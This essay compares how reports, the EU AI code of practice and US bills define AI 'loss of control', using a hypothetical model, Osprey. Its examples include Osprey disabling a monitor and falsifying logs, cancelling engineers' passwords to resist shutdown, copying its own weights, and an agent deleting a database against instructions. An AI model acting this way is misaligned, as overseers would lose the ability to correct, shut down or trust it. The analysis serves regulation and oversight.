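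Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people live better than before but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In an absolute loss, which is worse, people have to compete with machines for land and energy, and some can no longer afford necessities.

**Culture** depends on people to create ideas and pass them on. This roughly limits how far harmful ideas spread, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it eventually dies out. AI systems can write stories, recommend them and discuss them with millions of people, and they suffer no harm if the ideas are bad. They can also produce new variants of an idea far faster than people can find out which ones are good for them. A belief might then spread because AI systems tend to repeat it, even if it harms the people who adopt it.

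The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and those people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or leak documents. A government whose tax revenue comes from automated companies, and whose offices and weapons run on AI, has much less to fear from refusal. It may still hold elections, but it loses many of its practical reasons to care about voters. Countries that live off oil are a partial precedent. Many political scientists think governments become less accountable when they don't need to tax their citizens, though others dispute how large the effect is.

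Normally, people use one of these systems to correct another. Voters make governments regulate companies, and journalists expose ministers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all three could fail together. For example, automated companies might come to pay most of a country's taxes, which would make ministers reluctant to upset them. The companies might also own the AI systems that people get their news from, and the news might present automation as inevitable. Voters would then ask for less protection, the companies would automate faster, and their share of taxes would rise again. By the time a majority wanted to reverse course, it would have lost the wages, skills and political leverage needed to do so.

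AI might make existing problems worse even if no system disobeys anyone. Businesses and governments sometimes profit from things that harm people, and capable systems would pursue those profits more effectively. With such systems, a games company that earns more when children cannot stop playing would get very good at keeping them playing.

### Objections to the argument

Well-aligned AI would certainly help people keep their influence, though it is hard to say in advance by how much. If everyone had a loyal and intelligent AI adviser, it would warn them when they were losing influence and help them keep it. But a company's AI would be loyal to the company, and a warning doesn't help much when the problem lies in everyone's incentives. Suppose a mayor's adviser correctly tells her that automating the town's services will leave the town dependent on a supplier. The neighbouring town has already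 automated and cut its taxes, so residents and businesses are moving there. She may understand the problem perfectly and automate anyway. The strongest argument that aligned AI would prevent the loss of influence is probably that loyal advisers could help the two mayors reach an agreement, but each mayor would have to believe that the other would keep it.

Economists have reasons to doubt the first step. Automation has replaced a great deal of labour over two centuries, but the 2025 edition notes that in the long run it has tended to raise average wages without lasting damage to employment. The 2026 edition cites recent studies in the United States and Denmark that found no effect of AI on total employment, and others that found fewer young people had jobs in the occupations most exposed to it.

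The reply is that the historical pattern comes from machines that did some tasks and left others to people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that does nearly everything more cheaply than people can. Economists sometimes answer with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specialising where they are least bad. The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. After the tractor arrived, horses still did some work comparatively well, but farmers kept far fewer of them. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that disempowerment has begun, but much weaker against the claim that it would follow if AI became good enough. Economists disagree about whether AI will become that good.

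If everyone owned shares in automated companies, people might not need wages, and society might be rich and well governed. But most people own very little capital, and governments would have to distribute it more broadly at a time when they had less reason to listen to the public. Ownership is also only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it. This suggests that a country would be in a much better position if it spread ownership while it still needed its workers than if it waited.

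In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although the chemicals were useful and profitable. Others will say that people would likewise notice a loss of human influence and stop it. But those governments could measure the damage, and substitutes were available. Nobody has a comparable way to measure human influence, and a country that gave up AI in its economy or army would have no obvious substitute. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop such measurements, in effect admitting that the argument cannot yet be tested properly.

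The argument's most serious weakness is its lack of measurements. Most people in history had very little influence over their governments, so it is unclear how much influence "humanity" has to lose, or how anyone could tell that it was gone. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that even the worst kings needed peasants and soldiers, and that losing even that leverage would be new. That seems a good reason to study the problem, but nobody has evidence that the three systems would reinforce each other strongly enough to make the loss permanent.

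### The Singapore Consensus

The government of Singapore brought researchers together in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on priorities for technical work on AI safety. In both editions of the resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, loss of control includes people passively ceding control to AI as well as AI systems actively undermining it. The loss-of-control chapter in the 2026 edition of Bengio's report has a narrower scope, although Bengio sits on the steering committee of the consensus, which describes itself as a companion to his report.

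*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Chinese government. All of them speak for themselves, not their employers. The paper is evidence that American and Chinese experts can agree on a list of problems that includes both kinds of loss of control, but not that their governments would.

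The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Warnings about active loss of control also became more urgent. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described early signs in laboratories. In July, Casper and Mindermann wrote that abilities and behaviour that undermine control were "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". For example, a model's good behaviour in a test is much less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested.

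The 2026 edition also discusses AI companies' growing use of AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. Human staff may struggle to understand or verify this oversight. The practice can involve both passive and active loss of control. If employees approve an AI's assessment of the next model without being able to check it, they have handed over a decision. If the AI doing the checking is misaligned, it could approve a model with the same fault.

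Casper and Mindermann want research on how to verify such AI overseers. The consensus is less helpful for the rest of society. It is explicitly a list of technical research priorities, not a policy document, so it mostly excludes the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, such as protecting people's political influence. Its proposals on resilience concern incidents and misuse, like faster repairs to vulnerable software. Those would help a country recover from an attack, but not regain skills, such as writing a budget, that nobody had learned for thirty years.

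### What a minister would miss

Before the finance ministry adopts Osprey, the minister has to decide whether to let the model draft the national budget. She has time to read only one source on loss of control.

| What she reads | What she would probably ask for | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control chapter in the 2025 edition | Someone with a duty to check the drafts | Evidence on how quickly the checkers' own skills might fade |
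| Loss-of-control chapter in the 2026 edition | Limits on Osprey's access and permissions, and tests for deception | The ministry's growing dependence on a system that passes every test |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Economists who can still write a budget, and a plan for when wages no longer supply most taxes | How to find out whether Osprey is falsifying its logs |
| The Singapore Consensus of 2026 | Proof that any AI used to check Osprey is itself trustworthy | How to keep ministers and voters in charge of the budget |

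The second row is the most troubling, because the 2026 edition is the most recent general assessment and its loss-of-control chapter is where a busy official would naturally look. If she followed all of its advice, Osprey would have no power to make payments and would pass its tests honestly, but the ministry would still end up with nobody who could do the work. The chapter on autonomy has a more useful proposal for "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. The ministry could switch Osprey off for one budget round every few years and see what happened. But she might not do this because, as the same chapter points out, people hand work to AI for convenience, and a drill takes that convenience away.

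These differences of scope do not follow national lines. The same chair oversaw both editions of the report, and 29 countries nominated experts to the panel for both, yet in thirteen months passive loss of control went from a branch of the main diagram to a footnote. If American and Chinese officials turn out to mean different things by "loss of control", the reason could be rivalry, but it could also be that they read different chapters.

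## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act put wording from the Bletchley Declaration into law. The act entered into force in August 2024, nine months after the summit, and opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which legislators explain their reasons. *Recital 110*, published online by the European Commission, concerns the "systemic risks" of general-purpose AI models. In it, legislators wrote that "international approaches" had identified a need to pay attention to certain risks. They did not name the approaches, but the first risk listed clearly comes from the Bletchley Declaration, since both texts contain the phrase "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

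The legislators listed other risks separately. Models could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Models could also control physical systems, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves or train other models. The list ends with discrimination, disinformation, threats to privacy, and single events whose harm could spread to as much as an entire city.

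The recital therefore treats a model copying itself as a separate risk from issues of control. This division is odd, because a model could escape shutdown by copying itself. Legislators may have collected phrases from several documents without sorting them. They had little need to sort them, since a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The duties are in the Act's articles, which deal with systemic risk in general and do not single out control.

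### How the phrase became a category

The recital never uses the words "loss of control". They came with a code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies show that they comply with the Act, and which the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, use "loss of control" for the danger of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They add a list of possible sources:

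- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, such as a model's ability to work out that someone is testing it
- self-replication and self-improvement
- deception
- resistance to changes in the model's goals
- power-seeking behaviour
- creating or improving other AI without human direction

The drafters cite recital 110 as one basis for their categories, so the path from the Bletchley Declaration to the code is fairly well documented. The code treats self-copying and the training of other models, which the recital lists separately, as sources of loss of control. It also changes "human intent" to "human intent or values" and drops the word "unintended". A terrorist who orders a model to resist shutdown could therefore cause loss of control under the code, which the Declaration had left doubtful.

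The definition does not specify which humans must lose control. The more sensible reading is that nobody can reliably direct the model, not just that the developer can't. If only the developer counted, every model with published weights would be out of control from the day of its release, because the developer cannot shut down other people's copies. The code clearly does not treat such models that way, since it allows companies to publish weights and even ends the duty to guard them at that point. If a thief runs a stolen copy of Osprey and it follows the thief's orders, that is therefore a security problem and not a loss of control.

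The code deals with the four meanings of loss of control in different places.

| Meaning | Where the code deals with it | Must a signatory always assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting against its developers | "Loss of control" | Yes |
| Developers losing track of models | A separate commitment on security | Yes, until it publishes or deletes the weights, unless a more capable model is already public |
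| States losing control of proliferation | Weapons and "cyber offence" | Yes |
| Humanity losing influence | Examples such as "concentration of power" and democratic processes | It must consider them, but need go further only if it finds a systemic risk |

The security row overlaps with the one above it. The code uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", both for theft of a model's weights and for a model moving its own weights, and it includes AI models among the insiders a company must guard against.

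The code gives humanity's loss of influence the weakest coverage. The finance ministry that can no longer write a budget could still direct Osprey, modify it or switch it off, so its case falls outside the definition. It might fit one of the broader examples, but a company would first have to decide that the danger was systemic. The code treats fundamental rights similarly. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, recounts that early drafts listed infringements of those rights as a core systemic risk, and that the third draft moved them to a category that applies only if a company finds such a risk. The drafters reasoned that developers cannot foresee everything others will do with a general-purpose model. The same reasoning applies to a ministry that gradually loses the ability to do its job.

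### What a signatory must do

Suppose Osprey's developer has signed the code. Loss of control is one of four risks that the code treats as systemic from the outset, so the company must assess it even if Osprey seems harmless. The company has to write scenarios of how people might lose control of the model, test the model for relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

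The company must also define measurable levels of risk, which the code calls tiers, including at least one higher than any Osprey has reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. It may continue to develop, sell or use Osprey only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to reveal what the model can do. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

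By the time Osprey goes on sale, the company must send a report on all of this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to explain why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

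These duties are demanding, but the company sets the tiers itself and decides what is acceptable. A developer that wanted to release Osprey quickly could set the dangerous tier just above the model's test results. To address this, the code requires the company to justify its choices to officials and to divide responsibility internally. Whoever monitors the risk at senior level must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of roles as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying, and offers companies a checklist.

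A company might also argue that Osprey adds little danger because its rivals' models are just as risky. The AI Office will accept such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* ("Brussels AI Office draws red lines for risky models"). The argument has some force for weapons knowledge, since a second model does less additional harm by repeating a recipe that is already public. It has hardly any force for loss of control, because the existence of a rival model that disobeys instructions doesn't make Osprey more likely to follow them.

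If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that moves its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

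Loss of control does not have its own row. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the view that losing control is itself a harm from the more common view that it is a dangerous state which may lead to harm. The code's definition fits either view, but its deadlines follow the second. If Osprey disabled its monitor and an engineer caught it before anything broke, the company would have at most a "near miss". It would have to consider this in its next assessment, and perhaps revise its report to the AI Office, but none of the deadlines would apply. This seems a weakness, because officials would want to hear early about a model that evades its monitor, even if it does no damage. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act itself required developers to report the breach of the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but that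 future incidents may not be covered.

### When the Commission can enforce the duties

The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* states. The code's drafters also note that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In July 2026 an amending law postponed many of the Act's rules, but the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the delay as applying to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, and leaving the core requirements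 unchanged. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself.

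In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for companies to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German article that relays reporting by Heise. Among other things, OpenAI models had used websites or communication channels that the company's internal rules prohibited. Visiting a forbidden website falls far short of permanently escaping everyone's control, so the spokesman was using "control" in a sense close to the code's. The remark suggests that officials will use the word even when there has been no catastrophe, though a comment to journalists is not a legal interpretation.

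### Does a deleted database count?

The coding agent that wiped a production database against instructions is the case on which Stix and colleagues find that the code's definition and that of the 2025 International AI Safety Report part ways. They count it under the code because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the report, because the path to regaining control was simple. (The report's 2026 wording gives the same answer.)

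They conclude that the definitions also imply different timelines. By the code's definition, loss of control has arguably begun, and even a model that cheats to raise its test score might be an example. They found it implausible that any model then on the market met the report's definition. Rival governments did not cause this difference. Bengio, who chairs the report, also chaired one of the working groups behind the code's safety chapter, and the two texts appeared within six months of each other.

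The code's wording partly supports Stix and colleagues. It lists "direct, modify, or shut down" as alternatives, so losing one of these abilities is enough, even though the user could still switch the agent off. An agent that does what its user has just forbidden also looks misaligned with human intent, the first source the code lists.

But people can be able to direct a model reliably and still fail once. One deleted database shows that an instruction failed, while only a pattern of such failures would show that people had lost the ability to direct the model. The code lists "lack of performance reliability" among the tendencies that can contribute to systemic risks in general, but not among the sources of loss of control. The omission suggests that the drafters had in mind models that resist direction more than models that make mistakes, though it is not decisive, since the code only lists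 sources from which the risk "may emerge".

The thresholds for systemic risk narrow the definition further. Under the Act, such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale. One company's lost database meets none of these conditions, because a badly written script could have deleted it and the damage stopped at that company. The code classes loss of control as systemic in advance, as Stix and colleagues could point out, so a developer need not apply the conditions and may not use them to avoid an assessment. But the drafters also tell readers to settle doubtful cases by the probability and severity of harm and by the Act's definition of systemic risk. The case looks different if thousands of companies use a model with the same fault, because the fault could then spread.

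It is also unclear who would be responsible for the database. The safety chapter binds companies that provide models, but another company may have built the coding agent around one of those models. The model's developer has to consider such foreseeable uses, while the company that sold the agent might have no duties under the chapter.

Stix and colleagues' reading therefore fits the definition well, but it fits the code as a whole less well. The code doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular event is loss of control. It defines loss of control as a risk that companies have to assess, and a deleted database is evidence about that risk. If Osprey had deleted the database, the developer would have to consider what the failure revealed about the model, and if the lost data amounted to serious harm to property, it would have 15 days to tell the AI Office.

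This also explains why the drafters could not simply borrow the report's definition. A scientific report can reserve "loss of control" for disasters that nobody can easily undo. But a developer with a duty to prevent only those disasters could argue that the duty did not apply, because a working off switch gave it a clear path to regaining control.

### How companies fill the category

Companies that assess this risk use different names for it. xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, use "loss of control" as a heading in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind refers to misalignment, and some other companies refer to autonomy. Under the code, loss of control is the outcome to avoid, misalignment is a tendency of the model, and autonomy is an ability.

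The choice affects what a company looks for. If an Osprey could run a business alone for a month but had never disobeyed an order, a test of autonomy would flag it and a test of misalignment would not. Only the misalignment test would flag a cruder version that ignored instructions but got confused after ten minutes. Large-scale loss of control would probably require both the ability to act alone and the tendency to disobey, and a company cannot safely wait for it to happen in order to measure it.

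The code pushes signatories to measure abilities, whatever heading they use. Their tiers must refer to what a model can do, and tendencies are an optional addition. Google DeepMind's heading names a tendency, but its policy commits it to assess capabilities that could help a system "undermine human control", as Stix and colleagues report. Measuring abilities has a practical advantage, since a capable model may behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it, whereas it is harder for a weak model to fake an ability it lacks. But this approach can miss agents like the one that deleted the database, which was disobedient without being especially powerful. A developer could place such an agent in its lowest tier and still follow the code, even if the agent's behaviour fits the definition of loss of control.

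OpenAI has discussed loss of control among the societal impacts in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had outlined how its safety work fits the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example framework that companies without one can use as a template. It repeats the code's definition of loss of control (METR, 2025). METR based an earlier version, written for a hypothetical developer, on a draft of the code. That version is available in English, French and Chinese.

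| Company | Term it uses | Signed the safety chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Loss of control | Yes, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright |
| Naver | Loss of control | No |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | Yes, through Google |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, in system cards | Yes |

The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign. He also reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, an accusation that did not concern the meaning of loss of control.

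The terms a company uses are a poor guide to its obligations. Naver uses the code's term but hasn't signed the code, while Google has signed it even though its AI laboratory prefers another word. If Naver offered a model in Europe that was among the most advanced, the Act would still require it to assess systemic risks. Naver would also have to persuade the AI Office that its own idea of loss of control was good enough, without being able to rely on the code.

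## American bills and statutes, and developers losing track of models

The European code defines loss of control but sets no separate deadline for reporting it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a loss of control that injures someone, but does not define the term. On the same day, two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that defines loss of control so broadly that it could include a chatbot writing too long an answer.

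SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's rescinded order. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

### What California counts as an incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents". The text of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, lists four:

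| Incident | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone or something accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a model's weights without authorisation | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | It causes harm |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

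A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires the model to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

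Control therefore comes up in three of the four incidents, but the act doesn't define it in any of them. The legislators' opening findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Only loss of control is plainly a malfunction. The act also lists theft of weights as a separate incident, and courts usually assume that legislators did not mean to list the same thing twice. Both points suggest that the California legislators had in mind AI acting against its developers.

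But the same assumption implies that "loss of control" means something different from "evading the control" of a developer, and possibly something broader. Suppose Osprey runs the robot arms in a factory, and a faulty update cuts the connection through which the staff send it commands. The arms keep moving and break a worker's wrist. The staff have lost control of Osprey even though it hasn't evaded anyone, so the company would probably have to file a report.

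People who summarise the act fill the gap differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the incident as "loss of control of an agent", which would exclude a model that only answers questions. The law firm ZwillGen lists loss of control beside death and serious injury, as an outcome that can make an incident critical by itself. A developer that relied on ZwillGen's summary would report far more than the act requires.

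Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change three of the act's definitions. All three concern which models and companies the act applies to, and the requirement does not cover loss of control.

The missing definition matters little for now, because the injury requirement usually settles whether an incident must be reported. If a coding agent deletes a company's database and nobody is hurt, the developer has nothing to report, whether or not the incident was a loss of control.

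### What a developer must report, and when

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

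In its first incident, Osprey disabled a monitoring program and wrote a false log entry. Under the European code, this was a near miss with no reporting deadline. In California, the company would have to report it, even though nobody was hurt, if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If Osprey had disabled the program but logged this truthfully, it would have deceived nobody. The company would then have to report the incident in California only if someone was injured or the damage exceeded a billion dollars.

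There is a reasonable case for treating deception more strictly than open defiance. Engineers can respond to a model that defies them openly, but a deceptive model corrupts the logs and tests they would use to discover the problem. The exception for tests also makes sense, since a company that had to report every successful attempt to provoke deception might stop trying. But a model that disables its monitor openly has the same dangerous ability as one that does it secretly, and it seems strange to require companies to report only the secret case.

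The rule on stolen weights is harder to defend. In the second Osprey example, an employee sold a frontier model's weights to a buyer who used them to translate repair manuals. The company has no duty to file an incident report because nobody has been injured. If the buyer later used the model to attack a hospital and patients died, the company would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering the incident. But a company that has lost track of a copy would have difficulty finding out what the copy did.

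Large developers have some duties that apply before anyone is hurt. They must publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use. Osprey's open defiance might reach officials in one of these summaries, but only if the company thought the episode mattered to its assessment.

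Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

Unlike SB 53, the senators' bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines a "loss-of-control scenario." The definition lists seven alternatives, and an AI system has to meet only one.

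This covers cases of very different severity. In one, a news website tells Osprey to keep its summaries to 100 words, and Osprey miscounts and writes 120. In another, Osprey runs a city's waterworks and has learned to maximise the volume of water it delivers, whether or not the water is safe. When engineers try to shut it down because the supply is contaminated, it cancels their passwords and keeps pumping, and hundreds of people fall ill.

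| The AI system... | The long summary | The waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | Yes | Yes |
| B. deviates from rules that people established | Yes, if the word limit is a rule | Yes |
| C. alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | No | Yes, it cancels the passwords |
| D. operates beyond the intended scope | Arguably, since nobody intended 120 words | Yes |
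| E. pursues goals that people did not intend | Probably not, since it only miscounted | Yes |
| F. subverts oversight or shutdown | No | Yes |
| G. "otherwise" behaves unpredictably, so as to harm humanity | No | Perhaps, if one city is enough |

Under the bill, the 20 extra words in the summary are a loss-of-control scenario and therefore an "adverse AI incident", a category that also includes a foreign adversary turning an AI system into a weapon. The European wording is narrower because it refers to people losing the *ability* to direct a model reliably, which one long summary does not show.

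A judge might avoid this result by reading the word "otherwise" in alternative G to mean that A to F also cover only behaviour that harms humanity. That reading would exclude a model that successfully blocked its own shutdown but harmed nobody, and it seems very unlikely that the senators wanted this.

A better defence is that the definition does not trigger any penalty, so a developer would not be fined because its model wrote a long summary. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part before releasing them. Violations would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would collect data on how likely each model was to cause an adverse incident, then advise Congress on permanent rules. Researchers also have good reason to record small failures to follow instructions, since these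 may be early signs of larger ones.

Every model will exceed a word limit sooner or later, so the department would have to estimate the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario at close to 100% for all of them, and Congress would learn nothing from the figure. The testers could avoid this by reporting on the seven alternatives separately. A figure for alternative F alone, showing how often a model subverts oversight or shutdown, would be very useful.

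The senators put some other risks into separate categories. "Scheming behavior" means deceiving a system's designers or operators, for example by hiding the system's capabilities. Another category, weaponisation by adversaries or terrorists, corresponds to states losing control of proliferation. A third, "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", is the closest any of these American texts comes to describing humanity losing influence. It would not obviously cover the finance ministry, whose budgets were good and whose dependence on Osprey did not erode anyone's liberties.

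The bill's list of adverse incidents includes the theft of a model's weights only if the thief is an adversary who might turn the model into a weapon. The bill could also make theft slightly more likely, because the Secretary of Energy could request a model's weights, creating another copy to guard. However, a government laboratory may well guard its copy better than the company does.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and the tracker wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists that referral as the latest action. The bill's definition of "loss of control" has had no legal effect, but it is a useful comparison with California's SB 53, which Newsom signed the same day. California's legislators left the phrase undefined, while the senators defined it broadly enough to cover nearly every malfunction. If an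 American and a Chinese text differed this much, it would look like evidence that rivals understood the risk differently.

### Control as custody

When developers lose track of a model, they lose control of it in the sense of custody. A museum has this kind of control over a painting when the painting is in the building and the museum decides who may see it. If a thief takes the painting, the museum loses control of it, even though a painting cannot disobey.

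The shutdown duty in SB 1047, an earlier California bill, covered a model only if a developer controlled it. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Newsom vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a large model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the model and derivatives were "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included exact copies and copies that someone had modified or combined with other software.

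The bill did not define "controlled". Suppose there are three copies of Osprey. One runs on the developer's own servers. Another runs in a bank's data centre, under a contract that lets the developer switch it off remotely. The third is on the laptop of the man who bought the stolen weights. The developer plainly controls the first copy, probably controls the second, and does not control the third. It could therefore carry out a "full" shutdown while the third copy kept running.

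This also affects AI that acts against its developers. If Osprey copied itself to a server that its developer could not reach, the developer would arguably no longer control the copy. The shutdown duty would then not cover the copy, even though this is when people would most want to shut it down.

A duty to stop every copy of a model, wherever it was, would have been impossible to fulfill after a theft. It would also have prevented companies from publishing weights, since no company can switch off a model on a stranger's computer. Other parts of the bill dealt with escape. Developers had to protect their models against theft and misuse before training started. They also had to report "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, even if nobody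 had yet been injured.

The natural reading of "escape" in that list is that the model itself moves the weights, whereas a thief steals them or a careless employee releases them. The legislators put all of these events in the same item because each results in a copy that the developer no longer holds. But the remedy depends on the cause. If an employee leaked Osprey, the company should look at who has access to the weights, and if Osprey leaked itself, the company should also worry about the copies it still has.

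The bill's shutdown provision also touches on dependence, because it required a developer to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure before a full shutdown. For example, if a waterworks relies on the model and no longer has anyone who can run the pumps by hand, the developer has good reason to hesitate before shutting the model down, even though it can.

### A lost laptop and a lost model

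American officials used "loss of control" to mean losing custody of something long before they applied the phrase to AI. In 2017 the White House's budget office issued M-17-12, its guidance on how federal agencies should handle breaches of personal information. Its definition of a breach begins with "loss of control" of that information, followed by compromise, unauthorised disclosure and unauthorised acquisition. An official who leaves a laptop full of tax records on a train has caused a breach if a stranger could have read them, even if nobody did.

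A model's weights are also information, so the definition easily extends to them. An employee who copies Osprey's weights to a memory stick and loses the stick has caused the same sort of loss as the official on the train. Under a newer state law, SB 315, unauthorised access to weights is one of the triggers for reporting, and it is a data breach in the old sense. *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, a post on the law firm blog MS Law Group, compares the law's reporting rules to those for data breaches, but is only partly right that the trigger is now a model's behaviour and no longer compromised data.

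The lost tax records would get official attention sooner than a stolen model. The federal guidance counts even *potential* access to personal information as a breach, whereas under SB 53 a developer whose complete frontier model is stolen has no incident to report until the theft leads to death or injury.

The benefit of reporting a theft promptly is less obvious for model weights than for an ordinary data breach. People who learn that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, but if the developer withdraws Osprey from sale, the stolen copy will run as well as before. A prompt report would still let the police look for the thief and let hospitals and banks prepare for attacks that Osprey is good at. Since SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of the public record, the fear of embarrassing a company or revealing its secrets is a weak argument for waiting.

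A company that publishes a model's weights gives up custody on purpose and cannot get it back, as Bengio's report and Zeng's roundtable at Bletchley both noted. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification, so it covers publishing weights. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of the release. Its framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights only, so that duty ends when the weights go public. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including through open-source release.

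This makes the decision to publish the main thing to regulate. SB 1047 was the most explicit about that decision. Under the bill, a developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable a critical harm. The developer also had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications by other people. This approach is sensible because publication is irreversible, but developers would have to use the tests to predict what strangers with time, money and new techniques could do to a model over many years.

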